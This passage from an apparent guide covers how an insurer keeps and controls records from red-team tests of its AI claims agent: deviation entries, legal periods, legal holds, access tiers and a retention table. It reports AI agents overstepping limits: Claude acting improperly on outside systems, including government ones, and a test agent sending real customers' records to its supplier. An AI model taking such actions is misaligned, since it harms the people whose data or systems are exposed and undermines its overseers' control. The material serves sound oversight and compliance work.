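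If an outside firm hosts the test, as Irregular did for Anthropic, the firm may hold the network logs while the client holds the transcripts. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asks in a follow-up letter to Anthropic about the network logs and whether anyone at either company saw unusual activity before 23 July. To answer, a company needs the logs and a record of who looked at them. The insurer's contract should therefore require the testing firm to keep its logs for as long as the insurer keeps the transcripts, and to provide the logs on request.

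### A completed deviation entry

This entry records the unplanned deviation in which the insurer's test copy revealed a real customer's diagnosis.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and type | Deviation 4, unplanned; also an incident |
| Rule broken | Plan version 2, scope: made-up customers only |
| What happened | On Tuesday 9 March 2027 at 10:00, the copy answered a question about a made-up customer with a real woman's address and diagnosis |
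| Response | Tester B stopped at 10:01 and phoned the control team at 10:04; the control team lead took the copy offline at 10:12 |
| Cause | An engineer loaded a backup of the live system on 26 February to fix a fault and did not remove it; nobody checked the data before the test |
| Who was affected | The copy held 340 real customers' records; the agent sent three to the model's supplier, and a tester saw one of those |
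| Notification | Counsel told the data protection authority on 10 March at 16:20 and the three customers on 11 March |
| Results | Wrong payments still count; testers will repeat every attempt that seemed to reveal no data |
| Restart | The sponsor and the executive with no stake in the launch approved it on 15 March, after the control team had checked a clean copy |
| Evidence | Transcript 212, in the restricted store |
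| Closed | Control team lead, 24 March 2027 |

The entry gives the transcript's number but not the woman's name, so the whole team can read it. It also includes the time of each step so that an auditor can check the response against the policy's limits.

### What stored transcripts revealed in 2026

Anthropic found its fourth incident about seven months after it happened. If the company had deleted transcripts after six months, it would have lost the record of that incident before anyone looked for it.

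But storing the transcripts did not alert anyone. Anthropic began its review of 141,006 runs only after OpenAI's disclosure, and it acknowledged that both it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

When Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts, it first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. This removed about 98% of the material before Claude reviewed the rest. Within a week of each exercise, the insurer could run a similar search on a small scale, looking for outside addresses and real customers' names. A person would then read the matches and a random sample of the rest. The insurer should repeat the search whenever another company reports a fault that the insurer's own tests might share.

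Summaries would not have been enough for the investigation that followed, because Anthropic replayed parts of the runs, which required the complete text and the same version of the model. Under its agreement, METR also gets transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. If a company kept only the transcripts of known incidents, an investigator would have no ordinary runs for comparison.

### Periods that the law sets

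| Rule | Records covered | Minimum period | When it starts | Does it apply today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 18 | Technical documentation and quality-management documents for high-risk systems | 10 years | When the system goes on the market or into service | No, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 19 | Logs that high-risk systems generate automatically | 6 months | Not stated | No, same dates |
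| Code of Practice, Measure 10.1 | Descriptions of the model, its evaluations and results, and its safeguards | 10 years | When the model goes on the market | Yes, for signatories |
| Code of Practice, Measure 9.4 | Information about serious incidents | 5 years | On the date of the incident or of the document, whichever is later | Yes, for signatories |
| California, SB 53 | Information removed from safety documents before publication | 5 years | Not stated | Yes |
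| New York, RAISE Act | The same | 5 years | Not stated | No, from 1 January 2027 |

Article 18 of the AI Act comes closest to covering a red team's own files, because the Act's list of technical documentation includes test logs and signed test reports. It is unclear whether "test logs" means every transcript. Future of Life Institute's *Article 18* also includes a rule that financial institutions keep this documentation with the files that financial services law requires. Article 19 covers automatically generated logs instead. Providers must keep these for at least six months "to the extent such logs are under their control" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*), though other laws can change that minimum.

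The Code of Practice requires a detailed description of each evaluation, including its results, but this requirement doesn't mention transcripts. The text published by the Future of Life Institute also requires signatories to keep track of their key decisions about risk, but doesn't specify for how long. Signatories may leave that information in several places and compile it when the AI Office asks, which is risky if the people who know where it is have left. The ten-year period starts when a model goes on the market, so it never starts for models that don't. For those, a developer could count from the last day it used the model.

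The retention period for an incident report runs from the later starting date. If a developer discovers and reports in August 2027 that its model attacked someone in January, it must keep the report until August 2032. Under the code, the record should include the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the company's response and the root cause. It should also cover related patterns such as near misses, which a company can supply only if it kept records of tests in which nothing serious happened.

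The two state laws are much narrower. Under *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), a developer that redacts a safety document it has to publish must keep the unredacted information for five years. This period would most naturally run from the date of publication. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same rule, and neither law sets a retention period for transcripts or other test records.

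New York nearly adopted stricter record-keeping rules. According to the National Law Review, the version of the law that the governor first signed, in December 2025, required developers to record and retain information about their tests, and to keep unredacted safety protocols for as long as the model was deployed and for five years afterward. Amendments in March 2026 replaced that version before it took effect.

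### Choosing a period where the law sets none

None of these periods seems to bind the insurer, because it rents its model and its claims agent appears to fall outside the high-risk list. It can base its own periods on how late a fault might be discovered and how long someone could sue over it.

Under German law, for example, an ordinary claim generally expires three years after the end of the year in which it arose and the claimant learned of it. If the agent underpays a customer on 31 March 2028, its last day in service, and she notices that summer, she can sue until the end of 2031. Keeping plans, findings and decisions for five years after the tested version leaves service would cover that case with more than a year to spare. Some claims last longer, so lawyers should check the limits in each country where the insurer operates.

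Full transcripts can be kept for less time, because most will never matter. Two years would be well over the seven months that Anthropic's oldest known incident went unnoticed, and would let testers compare results with later exercises. Storage costs are a poor reason to delete text sooner, since 600 email exchanges of 50 kilobytes each take up only 30 megabytes. Transcripts that prove a finding should be kept with the finding.

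### Pressures to delete

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation forbids keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires, but it doesn't set a number of years. The chance that data might be useful one day is not a sufficient reason to keep it. A transcript about made-up customers raises few problems, though it may still contain testers' names. If a transcript contains a real diagnosis, the insurer could make a copy with the identifying details masked and delete the original 90 days after closing the deviation.

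Some material is unlawful to keep for any length of time. The tester should follow counsel's procedure for it, and the record should show only that the event occurred, when it occurred, and whom the company told.

A transcript with working instructions for a weapon or cyberattack is dangerous for as long as it exists. The team can usually delete the model's answer once two people have graded it and the retest is over. Two people should grade it because nobody can recheck the grades after the answer is deleted. Later retests need the testers' prompt but not the old answer, so the team should keep the prompt under restricted access.

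Companies may also want to delete records that an opponent could use in court. Deleting them on a regular schedule is generally lawful in the United States. In *Arthur Andersen v. United States* (2005), which concerned an accounting firm that had shredded documents about its client Enron, the Supreme Court noted that managers may tell staff to follow a valid retention policy in ordinary circumstances. Circumstances are no longer ordinary once the company expects a lawsuit or investigation. A schedule that deletes everything after 30 days would leave opponents less evidence, but it would also destroy the company's proof that it had acted carefully.

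### How a legal hold works

A legal hold is an instruction to stop deleting records that may be relevant to a dispute. Suppose a lawyer for the woman whose diagnosis the agent revealed writes to the insurer on 15 June 2027, a week before it is due to delete transcript 212.

1. Counsel issues the hold the same day and lists the records it covers, including the transcript, network logs, deviation entry and staff messages about the event.
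2. The security officer switches off automatic deletion for those records, and counsel asks the model's supplier to keep its copies.
3. Everyone who has relevant records confirms in writing that they will not delete or alter them.
4. Counsel checks every three months whether the hold is still necessary.
5. When the dispute ends, counsel lifts the hold in writing, and the security officer deletes whatever is past its normal date.

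The hold does not need to cover unrelated tests. If the woman asks the insurer to erase her data during the hold, EU law lets the insurer keep what it needs to defend the claim, but only for that purpose. If a US federal court finds that a party destroyed electronic evidence to keep it from an opponent, it may tell the jury to assume that the evidence was unfavourable to that party, or decide the case against that party.

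A court can also order a company to keep records. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and others, a US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. The duty to keep new chats ended that September. A company that wants to honour its deletion promises should avoid collecting sensitive data, because a court might stop it from deleting that data.

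### Who may open the transcripts

Storing records separately by sensitivity makes it easier to keep evidence without exposing it. The insurer could put plans, reports and the deviation log in an ordinary project folder, and transcripts, network logs and attack wording in a restricted store. A third, sealed store would hold real personal data and dangerous answers. Opening it would take two people, and the system would record who read what.

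The agent under test should not be able to reach any of these stores. Anthropic reports that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions in the four incidents, but a company should not rely on agents behaving this way. Sending logs out of the test environment as they are created, to storage where nobody can overwrite them, protects them from agents and from staff who might want to hide a mistake.

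Redaction lets more people read a record but limits what they can learn from it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude acted improperly on outside systems, some belonging to US government agencies. Anthropic left out the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and gave less detail than usual. These are good reasons, but readers can't check Anthropic's judgement that the cases had minimal real-world impact. An outside investigator could check it using the original records, so a company should never replace its only complete copy with a redacted one.

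### A decision record for the board

The record of the release decision is often the shortest, and a line in the minutes such as "approved after testing" doesn't show what the directors knew. *From Battlefield to Boardroom* (Janssen, 2026) proposes a fuller record for boards that approve an AI strategy. It lists the assumptions behind the strategy, the strength of the evidence for each, unresolved exposures, management's response, the decision, and the conditions for reviewing it. Managers may correct factual errors in the red team's report but may not soften its findings.

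Each assumption gets one of six grades: documented, tested, inferred, asserted, contradicted or unknown. For the insurer's €5,000 limit, "a person checks every payment to a new account" might count as tested, because testers tried to get round the check. "The supplier will warn us before it changes the model" counts as merely asserted if it rests on a salesperson's email. "Our staff would notice a series of false claims" may be unknown, which also counts as a finding. A director who sees these grades can approve the higher limit on condition that the supplier's promise is written into the contract.

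Nobody has tested the record in practice. Janssen acknowledges this and proposes ways to test it, such as asking boards to review the same strategy with and without the red-team material. An easier proposal is to have independent reviewers grade the same assumptions, then measure how much they agree. They might well disagree, because the grades overlap. For instance, an assumption supported by a recent audit report could be graded as either "documented" or "tested".

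The record also concerns business strategy rather than the test of a particular model, so to use it for a release decision, the insurer should add the system version, the open findings, the name of whoever accepted the remaining risk, and any objection from the testers. Janssen warns that the full method takes a lot of resources and should be reserved for major commitments. For a higher payment limit, one page signed by the sponsor is enough. The grades are worth adopting even without evidence that they improve decisions, because they take only a few minutes to fill in and make a weak assumption harder to overlook.

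### A retention table for the insurer

A legal hold overrides every period below, as does any longer legal minimum that applies to the company. "End of service" means the day the tested version of the agent goes out of use.

| Record | Keeper | Who may read it | Period | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, approvals, system version and settings | Red-team lead | Everyone in the exercise; auditors | 5 years after end of service | Outlasts most customers' claims |
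| Ordinary transcripts and network logs | Security officer | Testers, graders, control team, investigators | 2 years after the test | Allows late discoveries and comparison with later tests |
| Transcripts with real personal data | Security officer | Privacy officer, counsel, named investigators | 90 days after the deviation is closed; then only a masked copy, for the ordinary period | Data protection law |
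| Dangerous answers | Security officer | Two qualified graders | Until grading and retesting are over, and no more than 1 year | Danger if they leak |
| Attack wording | Security officer | Testers and engineers who need it | Same as the finding | Needed for retests |
| Findings, grades, repairs and retests | Red-team lead | System owner, engineers, auditors, teams using the same model | 5 years after end of service | Shows what the insurer knew and fixed |
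| Deviation log and escalation record | Control team lead | Everyone in the exercise; sponsor; auditors | 5 years after end of service | Needed to interpret the findings |
| Incident records | Control team lead | Board, counsel, auditors, investigators | 5 years after the incident, the record or end of service, whichever is latest | Follows the Code of Practice and covers later claims |
| Release decision | Board secretary | Board, sponsor, system owner, testers, auditors | 10 years after the decision | Short, free of customer data, and useful for comparing decisions |
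| Material that is unlawful to hold | Nobody | Only those whom counsel's procedure names | None | The law forbids keeping it |
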